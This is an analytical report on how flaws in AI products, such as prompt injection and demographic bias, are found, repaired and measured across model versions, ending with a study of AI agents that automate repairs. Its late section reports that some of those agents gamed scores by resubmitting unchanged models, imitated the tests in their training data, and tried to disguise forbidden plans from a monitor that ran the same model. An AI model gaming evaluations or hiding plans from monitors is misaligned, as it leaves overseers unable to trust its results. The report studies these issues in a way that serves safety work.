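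A developer could avoid this by reserving part of its effort for rare catastrophic risks and ranking other flaws by how much harm a repair would prevent. It would still have to decide how much effort to reserve. But the specialist who tests whether a model can help design a pathogen is rarely the person who would compare error rates between groups of job applicants, so the two kinds of work compete mainly when both require retraining the same model.

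## Records of how many flaws are fixed, and how fast

A firm can give a flaw high priority and still leave it unfixed for years. Some of the best evidence on how often firms repair AI products comes from penetration tests, in which a firm pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses they find. The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 tests of nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of their findings in AI applications high-risk, compared with 12% of all findings. The organisations had resolved 38% of the high-risk AI findings, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest rate for any type of test.

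Cobalt ran all the tests and sells them, so it gains if AI security looks poor. Its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) describes the unresolved share as "2 out of 3", although the figure in the data is 62%. Cobalt's customers are organisations that build or run software, such as an education company with an AI tutor and a finance company with a fraud detector. Firms that never pay for a test may behave differently. The records also contain little about demographic bias, which the usual severity scales do not grade.

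### Who could have fixed the open flaws

The tests examine whole applications, and the developer of the underlying model cannot repair many of the flaws they find. According to Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), the most common finding in its 2024 AI tests was SQL injection, at 19.4%. In this old type of attack, someone types a command into a form and the application's database runs it. Another 9.7% of findings were flaws that let an attacker store harmful code in a page that other people visit. Both are ordinary web flaws that come from mistakes in the customer's own code.

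Prompt injection made up 11.5% of findings. Customers can limit the damage it does but usually cannot retrain the model. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, attributes the low repair rate largely to flaws inside models, which customers often cannot fix directly. This is plausible, but testing it would require sorting the unresolved findings by who could have repaired them, since customers can fix some flaws, such as SQL injection, themselves.

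In the 2025 data, customers took an average of 19 days to fix a serious AI flaw, the shortest time for any type of test. But that average covers only flaws that were fixed. If a firm fixes two easy flaws in 19 days and ignores eight others, its average is still 19 days.

Cobalt and Cyentia prefer the half-life, which is the time it takes to fix half of all findings, including those still open, so a firm that has fixed two of its ten findings has not reached its half-life. For high-risk findings of every kind, the half-life was 10 days in the fastest tenth of organisations and 249 days in the slowest tenth.

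The rise from 21% to 38% may understate recent progress. Cobalt began testing AI applications in 2022, so the two years' samples probably share many early tests. If the number of findings doubled between the two reports and the repair rate for the old ones stayed at 21%, customers must have fixed 55% of the new ones. They may also have fixed some of the old ones since the first report. Even so, AI applications started far behind. When their repair rate was 21%, the rate for serious findings across all tests was 69%, according to the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025).

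### Whether the backlog is shrinking

A better repair rate does not necessarily mean fewer open flaws, because the number still open also depends on how many flaws people find:

open flaws = flaws found × share unresolved

The share of high-risk AI findings left unresolved fell from 79% to 62%. Even so, the number unresolved would rise if high-risk findings grew by more than about 27% (0.79 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 1.27). The table starts from 1,000 findings in the first year, of which 790 were unresolved.

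| Growth in findings | Findings in the second year | Still open | Change in open flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 620 | −22% |
| 4% | 1,040 | 645 | −18% |
| 27% | 1,274 | 790 | None |
| 79% | 1,790 | 1,110 | +40% |

A reliable figure for the growth is hard to find, and the closest is from HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms. Its *Security Research Report 2026* (2026) puts the rise in valid reports of AI flaws at 222% over two years, which is 79% a year if the growth was steady. But HackerOne (2025) had already announced a 210% rise in a single year. If both figures count the same things, reports grew only about 4% in the latest year (3.22 ÷ 3.10 = 1.04). The open flaws in the table rose by 40% if reports grew by 79%, but fell by 18% if reports grew by 4%.

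The 2025 rise in AI reports may simply reflect wider testing. The number of HackerOne programmes that covered AI grew faster than the number of reports, rising by 270% to 1,121, so the average programme received about 16% fewer AI reports than the year before.

The overlap between Cobalt's samples makes it more likely that the backlog is growing. If its testers had found the same number of high-risk AI flaws every year from 2022, adding a fourth year to the first three would have increased the total by a third, which is already more than 27%. However, some of the open flaws may be in products that no longer exist.

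In HackerOne's figures for all software, open valid reports rose by 131% between 2024 and 2026, while the average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62. In a steady queue, the number of open reports equals the number of new reports per day multiplied by the average number of days each stays open. If the average resolution time applied to all reports, new reports would have to have risen about fivefold (2.31 × 135 ÷ 62). HackerOne's bounty payments rose by only 10% in the latest year, so it is more likely that many reports stay open and are never counted in the average. HackerOne sells help with repairs, so it has an interest in a growing backlog.

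### Repair times for ordinary software

Ordinary software has much longer records. The review *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, November 2026) compared a decade of them. The median time to repair a flaw that outsiders reported in Google's Chrome browser was 50 days in 2020–2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For flaws whose reports named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. In a wider sample of 1,417 flaws in many vendors' products, the yearly median was between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026.

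Those medians held steady even though the number of publicly recorded software flaws more than doubled in 2026, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749. But like Cobalt's 19 days, the medians cover only flaws that were fixed. The share of flaws that get fixed varies far more, as the table shows. Project Zero and Big Sleep are Google projects that send a modest number of carefully checked reports. OSS-Fuzz is an automatic testing service that open-source projects build into their own work, and syzbot tests the Linux kernel automatically.

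| Source of the reports | How they reached the maintainers | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Selected | 87 | 94% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Part of the project's own work | 23,907 | 71% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after an outside firm's review | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

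Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in the severity, validity and age of their reports, so the method of reporting may not explain the whole gap. Maintainers have had less time to deal with the newest reports. But syzbot's low repair rate predates language models, which suggests that maintainers struggle with large volumes of reports whoever or whatever finds the flaws. The 38% repair rate for AI applications falls between those of the bulk and selected programmes, even though Cobalt's customers paid for their reports and presumably wanted them.

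Even after release, a fix can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines in large organisations. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, silent updates reached half of the vulnerable computers in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. Replacing a hosted model works like a silent update.

### Checking that a repair has worked

A programmer can fix an SQL injection flaw by changing the code so that the database always treats a user's text as data and never runs it as a command, however it is worded. Another programmer can read the changed lines to confirm this, and the tester can repeat the original attack to check that it fails. Lbath and colleagues count a patch as correct only if it removes the cause of the flaw without breaking the software, because a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. Even with these checks, about 7% of the 4,080 security fixes in a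 study they cite did not fully remove the flaw.

Prompt injection can't be fixed by correcting specific lines of code. The model receives its instructions and the material it is reading as one stream of text, and further training only makes it less likely to follow instructions hidden in that material. The training also changes weights that affect many other behaviours. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, tried 25 rewordings of each attack on GPT-4-series models, which are now old. Whether the models refused depended on the wording, so refusing one version was poor evidence that they would refuse the next.

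Repeating a test helps, but it takes many repetitions to rule out an attack that rarely succeeds. If an attack works 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that it will fail 50 times in a row. A tester needs to see about 300 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, and that result covers only attacks like those in the test. A determined attacker will keep changing the attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automatic attacker that learned from its failures was most effective after 10 rounds against Gemini and GPT-5.4, but after 300 against Claude, so a 50-round test would have made Claude look safer than it was.

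The same study found a defence that a firm can check much like a code patch. A fixed filter outside the model inspected each reply before it left the system, and it prevented every leak of a secret in 15,000 attacks. This works because the firm knows what the secret looks like, but a filter cannot recognise a biased hiring decision by inspecting one rejection.

Confirming that a bias is gone usually requires records of many decisions. In the invented hiring example, the model wrongly denied interviews to 2% of applicants from one ethnic group. Suppose an employer normally interviews 20% of applicants and compares 1,000 people from that group with 1,000 similar people from other groups. The margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, so the employer could not tell whether a correction had removed the 2-point gap. If all 200 employers pooled their records, the margin would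 shrink to about 0.25 points.

### Prompt injection in successive versions

Running the same test on each new version of a model shows whether a flaw has shrunk, even if nobody can prove that it has gone. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in 2026, on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what such an agent meets, this result would still be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of scenarios.

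A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it resists hostile instructions. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same simple set of tools and 40 computing tasks, and planted hostile instructions in the files and messages the models would read. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 3.2% for the most resistant model to 41.9% for the least. Models with higher scores on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning were only slightly more resistant, with a correlation of −0.28 between score and attack success. Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because they read more material.

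The same version of a model can also be secure in one product and weak in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Retests also need new attacks, because a developer may have trained its model on the old ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models and planned further competitions with new scenarios. A developer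 that ran both old and new attacks could see whether a known flaw had returned and whether attackers had found a way around the repair.

### Demographic bias in successive versions

Repeated tests of bias show less steady progress. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) measured bias in characters invented by five versions of OpenAI's GPT. Bias linked to names, ethnicity and sexual orientation fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and again in GPT-4o, but often rose in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. A developer who tested only up to GPT-4o might have concluded that the problem was nearly under control.

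*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, using 2,000 pictures of people in various occupations from each version. The average stereotype score rose from 28.9 in version 1.5 to 31.5 in version 2.1 and 32.5 in SDXL, then fell to 29.1 in version 3 Medium. The changes were modest, but SDXL, the worst of the four, was also one of the most widely adopted.

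Comparing only the oldest and newest versions would have hidden that rise and fall. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found the same problem in tests of code written by language models. In three model families, the gap between how often the code worked and how often it was secure widened and then narrowed. A study with two versions per family would have recorded only an improvement.

Bias can also change form as models change. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed, 2026) analysed 450,000 completions of phrases such as "Women can" by 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Early models often produced content about sexual violence, particularly in response to phrases about women. This content had disappeared by GPT-4. But given no other context, GPT-5 mentioned breast cancer in 7% of its completions about men and in none of 10,000 about women. Standard software for detecting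 toxic text did not flag this.

The disappearance of the violent content is an improvement. It is less clear whether the newer difference is harmful. In the example that Wyer and colleagues quote, GPT-5 seems to be listing questions the user might have, such as whether men can get breast cancer. The way a model completes an unfinished phrase is also weak evidence of how it would answer a woman who asked about her health. Still, the result shows that a test designed for an older form of bias may miss a new one.

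Developers' own tests can also be inconclusive. Anthropic reports mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5 on a set of safety tests that includes bias. Prompt injection and bias both remain problems, but the evidence of improvement is clearer for prompt injection, at least in Claude.

### What a sound measure would count

A useful record of repair would give the number of flaws found and how hard people looked for them, the number fixed, the results of retests on later versions, and the number of products still exposed. Cobalt's data cover the first two for its own customers. The tests of successive models cover the third, but not how many products still use the old versions.

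Suppose a developer finds 100 flaws in a model that 1,000 products use, and that every flaw affects every product. It fixes 60 of the flaws in a new version, but a retest of the following version shows that 12 have returned. Half the products use the hosted model and receive that version automatically. The other 500 run downloaded copies, and only 100 of them switch to it. The share of the original exposure that the developer has removed is

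share fixed × share still fixed × share of products updated = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 29%

The developer could truthfully report that it had fixed 60% of the flaws, although 71% of the exposure remained.

Retests should also check whether a fix has broken anything else. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether search results are relevant, and found that new versions got some cases wrong that older ones had got right, even when their average score improved. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was replaced with version 3.5, the rate of such losses was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. A firm that depends on those cases has good reason to keep the old version despite its known flaws.

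The number of exposed products is the hardest figure to obtain. A provider can count the customers who call a hosted model, but not the products those customers sell to others. For open-weight models, researchers can search public code and trace recorded descendants, though these searches miss private copies. Researchers found this way that most models fine-tuned from one flagged classifier had kept its unsafe file format. A developer could still publish how many customers remain on each hosted version and how often people download the old weights after a correction comes out.

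## Evidence on the money, staff and testing given to repair

Repair records show how many flaws were fixed, but not the money or staff time spent fixing them. No major developer appears to publish those figures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) picks out ten main points from the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering. They include roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, but no amount for safety or repair.

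Repair is also hard to separate from ordinary development. A single training run may teach a model both to write better code and to ignore instructions hidden in a web page, and the total cost does not show how much was spent on each. OpenAI describes its safety work as "tightly integrated" with development.

Budgets labelled "safety" often fund work other than fixing known flaws. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it then had to a team studying how to control AI far more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported, citing about six people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI never kept the promise. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports OpenAI's 2026 estimate that monitoring its most capable models for suspicious behaviour adds about 20% to the cost of running them. OpenAI did not say what share of its computing is monitored.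 Neither figure measures what OpenAI spends on fixing known flaws, and the two are too different to show a trend.

Firms that buy AI also combine repair with other spending in their budgets. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 41% of companies with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more on "responsible AI". That covers specialist staff, software and lawyers, so a firm could spend all of it without repairing a model.

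### What developers report about bias

Published test results are indirect evidence of effort. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports that developers released with 186 foundation models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It checked these for seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, privacy, environmental cost, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

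Reports were scored from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report got 0 if it did not mention an evaluation, 1 for a vague statement such as "our model can exhibit bias", 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the test and put the result in context. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and those by outside evaluators averaged 2.64.

The researchers' search method exaggerates that gap. They searched for outside studies of each subject, so they were unlikely to find one that didn't test it, but they counted developers' reports even if those did not cover the subject. The scores therefore show that detailed evidence about social impact comes mostly from outsiders, but not that a typical outsider is more than three times as thorough as a typical developer. Outsiders also cannot retrain a closed model, so the people who publish the most detail on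 its bias can seldom correct it.

Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on bias had declined. Meta reported detailed results for its early language models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release, and the researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. The table combines the researchers' quarterly averages into yearly figures.

| Average score for reports at release | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
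|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 17 | 38 | 74 | 47 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The bias score fell most, but its recent direction is unclear. It was 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third. Without the third quarter, the 2025 average would be 0.42. Only 11 models came out in the third quarter, and four reports with full detail on bias and seven with none would produce the same 1.09. The rise could be a recovery or reflect which developers released models that summer. Comparisons within one company, such as Meta, are better evidence of a decline because they do not depend on which developers are in the sample.

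The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, from a for-profit company, said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". This person added that companies often run such evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are legally required.

Sensitive content gets more attention partly because it threatens a company's reputation. One interviewee said that companies' risk management already covers toxic output, while bias and unequal performance are less closely linked to reputation.

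Another explanation was that bias depends so much on context that "there are no evals for them". This is overstated, since developers have had public bias tests for years, but the point about context has some support because the bias measured in CLIP varied with the test pictures. Ten interviews are enough to identify motives at some organisations but not to show how common those motives are, and the researchers had trouble recruiting people outside Europe and North America.

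The scores also measure reporting rather than testing or repair. A developer that published a rigorous test showing severe bias and didn't fix it would score 3, while one that found the same bias and removed it without telling anyone would score 0. Stanford HAI compared seven leading models on nine public tests of safety, fairness and related qualities, and only one developer had published results for more than two. It notes that developers also run internal tests but rarely disclose them in a form that outsiders can compare. The decline in bias reporting could therefore mean that developers test less, or only that they publish less.

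### Deployment and effort in figures

More than a billion people now use AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 16% of US employees use it at work every day. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) covers businesses, using a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. The capital spending figures in the table are a 2025 total reported by Tom's Hardware and 2026 plans reported by Fortune in October.

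*AI safety funder bulletin* estimates how much 11 philanthropic funders give to AI safety. The figures for research papers come from Stanford HAI. The figures for companies' own measures come from a survey that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey. The latest round of that survey covered about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. The staff figures are rough estimates.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | What it counts |
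|---|---|---|---|
| **Deployment** | | | |
| Capital spending | $410 billion (2025) | Up to $740 billion (2026, planned) | All capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, including some unrelated to AI |
| Organisations using AI | 88% (2025) | 89% (2026) | Regular use in at least one business function |
| Organisations scaling up AI | 38% (2025) | 44% (2026) | Those that have moved beyond trials, as a share of organisations using AI |
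| **Effort** | | | |
| Safety grants | $540 million (2025) | $1.8 billion (2026, expected) | Philanthropic grants for many purposes, including policy |
| Safety staff | 400 (2022) | 1,100 (2025) | Full-time equivalents at organisations working on AI safety, about half of them outside technical research in 2025 |
| Research papers | 1,278 (2024) | 1,521 (2025) | Papers on responsible AI at six leading conferences |
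| Firms acting on inaccuracy | 55% (2024) | 71% (latest round) | Firms that say they are actively reducing the risk |
| Firms acting on cybersecurity | 53% (2024) | 61% (latest round) | As above |
| Firms acting on fairness | 29% (2024) | 22% (latest round) | As above |

The last three rows are the most reliable to compare because the same survey asked about all three risks in both rounds. More firms reported working on inaccuracy and security in the later round, and fewer on fairness. If each round had covered 500 randomly chosen organisations, chance would produce a difference of more than about 5 points only one time in 20, so the 7-point fall in firms working on fairness is probably real. However, the samples were not random, and the firms described their own efforts.

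Part of the fall in work on fairness came from a drop in the share of firms that considered it a relevant risk, from 34% to 30%, but the work fell faster than that share. In 2024, the number of firms acting on fairness was equivalent to 85% of the number that considered it relevant. In the latest round, the figure was 73%, compared with 96% for inaccuracy.

The rows for money are not directly comparable. Safety grants for 2026 come to about 0.2% of the four companies' planned capital spending, but that ratio leaves out what developers spend on safety themselves, and it compares researchers' salaries and policy work with the cost of buildings and chips. Growth rates are slightly more informative. The funders expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, while capital spending will rise by about 80%. This source of safety money is therefore growing faster than capital spending,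 though from a tiny base. The bulletin's 2026 figures are also partly guesses about money that funders have yet to give, and some of it will go to subjects unrelated to repairing products, such as the welfare of AI systems.

The measured growth of research on responsible AI depends on which papers are counted. The number of responsible-AI papers rose by 19% in a year, but they have made up roughly 8% of all papers at the large general conferences since 2019, so the subject has grown about as fast as the rest of the field. Counts limited to a narrower definition of AI safety, which excludes fairness, show steep growth from almost nothing over the same years. Within the broader count, papers on security and safety grew by 23% in 2025 and those on fairness and bias by 13%.

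The share of organisations using AI has little room left to grow, so its rise from 88% to 89% does not show how much more each one relies on AI. The share that have moved beyond trials is a better measure of that reliance.

### The case that effort is falling behind

Stanford HAI concludes that responsible-AI work "is not keeping pace with the speed of AI deployment". It cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, but this on its own is weak evidence that products fail more often. It also cites the scarcity of published safety results, which is better evidence, but only about disclosure.

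Firms' own survey answers support the conclusion more directly. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that for nearly every risk, more firms consider it relevant than are acting on it. The average score for how well firms manage AI risks rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale, which means the typical firm is still putting basic practices in place. In the survey, 59% of firms named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle, and 48% named limited budgets.

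Firms have also become less confident in how they handle AI incidents. Among those that had experienced one, the share that rated their response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. Only 8% of firms, about 40 in the latest round, reported an incident, so different answers from a few of them could account for much of the fall.

These answers, together with the low repair rate for serious flaws in AI applications, are reasonable evidence that many firms deploying AI do too little to repair flaws. They provide much less evidence about the developers of shared models, who may be able to fix a flaw for thousands of firms at once.

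### Whether repair has to grow as fast as use

If a million more people start using a hosted model tomorrow, its developer doesn't have to fix its flaws a million more times. A simple formula separates the costs that grow with use from those that do not:

total cost of repair = F × (U + n × D)

F is the number of flaws, U is the cost of fixing one in the shared model, n is the number of products that need their own update, and D is the cost of each update.

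Suppose that fixing one flaw in the original model costs $1 million. If every product uses the hosted model and needs no further work, the total stays at $1 million as the number of products grows from 1,000 to 10,000, and the cost per product falls from $1,000 to $100. If every product instead runs a downloaded copy that costs $5,000 to update and test, the total rises from $6 million to $51 million. Flat repair spending could therefore be enough to fix every product that uses the hosted model, but it would leave most downloaded copies unrepaired.

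Even firms that use a hosted model have to test each new version. The number of flaws can also grow with use, because more users find more of them and firms use the model for tasks that its developer never tested. If a model were used in ten times as many products and had three times as many flaws, its developer would have to spend three times as much.

Repairing a shared model once, at its source, probably saves firms less when the flaw is demographic bias than when it is a security weakness in the model itself, because some of the bias comes from each firm's own data. The fall in firms' work on fairness is therefore more worrying than a similar fall in work on a flaw their supplier could fix. The firms that have cut back include some of those best placed to find and correct this kind of bias.

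### Using AI agents to make repairs

Automation could reduce the cost of each repair. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an AI agent that needed little human help to reduce failures such as political bias and excessive agreement with users. In a larger experiment in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten types of failure in small open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The failures included prompt injection, jailbreaks, invented facts and social bias, which here meant letting a person's demographic group influence what the model wrote about them.

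Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared the result with the others. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. They also had to avoid making the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

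The researchers measured how far each repair moved a model towards a perfect score:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model resists 60% of attacks and a repair raises that to 90%, the repair has closed 75% of the gap to full resistance. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one test and 16% on another would score 32%, below the simple average of 40%, and a method that made no progress on one of the tests would score zero. This discouraged agents from raising their score on one test at the expense of the others.

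The agents reduced all ten failures, and for each one their highest-scoring method also improved results on a test they had never seen. The methods that the researchers selected using that test also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and usually reduced the failure in simulated conversations. When agents worked towards a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so a repair that passes one benchmark may not have removed the flaw.

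Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the agents' method closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human idea, according to Anthropic. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents tested roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Some of the agents' lead comes from trial and error, and some from chance, because they kept the highest of many noisy scores.

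An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. But the total for five agents working for 48 hours is $960, not much less than the $1,200 for one researcher working for eight hours. Neither total includes the chips used for training. Agents save more by testing many methods without a person supervising each one.

### What automated repair cannot yet do

Agents need a test to work towards, and they could reduce prompt injection and social bias because researchers had already developed scores for both. There may be no score to improve for a flaw that nobody has noticed, or one that appears only after an agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the repairs would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which many shared models go through before they reach customers.

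Agents broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), most often by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the tests or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. However, the monitor that looked for cheating used the same Claude model as the agents, and the leaderboard studies suggest that a model may overlook mistakes it would make itself.

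Honest agents can also make mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving a developer confident in a repair that had failed. Chen and colleagues reply that their task carries less of this risk because tests chosen in advance, not human opinion, decide whether a method works. That is a fair reply for failures with good tests, but the risk then lies in the choice of tests. An agent could remove every bias a benchmark measures and still leave one it misses, such as a preference for younger applicants in one occupation.

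There is less evidence about leading models. In an early trial, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, using only about 2,400 training examples. The unfinished version then scored 65% on simulated conversations covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The unfinished version had already received some safety training before the trial, and the score covers only the ten failures.

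Automation also makes flaws cheaper to find, and software maintainers already struggle with reports that arrive in bulk. If agents halve the cost of a repair but find three times as many flaws, total spending on repair has to rise by half to fix the same proportion.

Firms that run downloaded copies of a model may gain the most from cheaper repair. Each method in the August experiment took about half an hour to train on one chip. Many of these firms could afford that, so they could correct their own copies instead of waiting for the developer. They would first need a way to measure the flaw in their own product.
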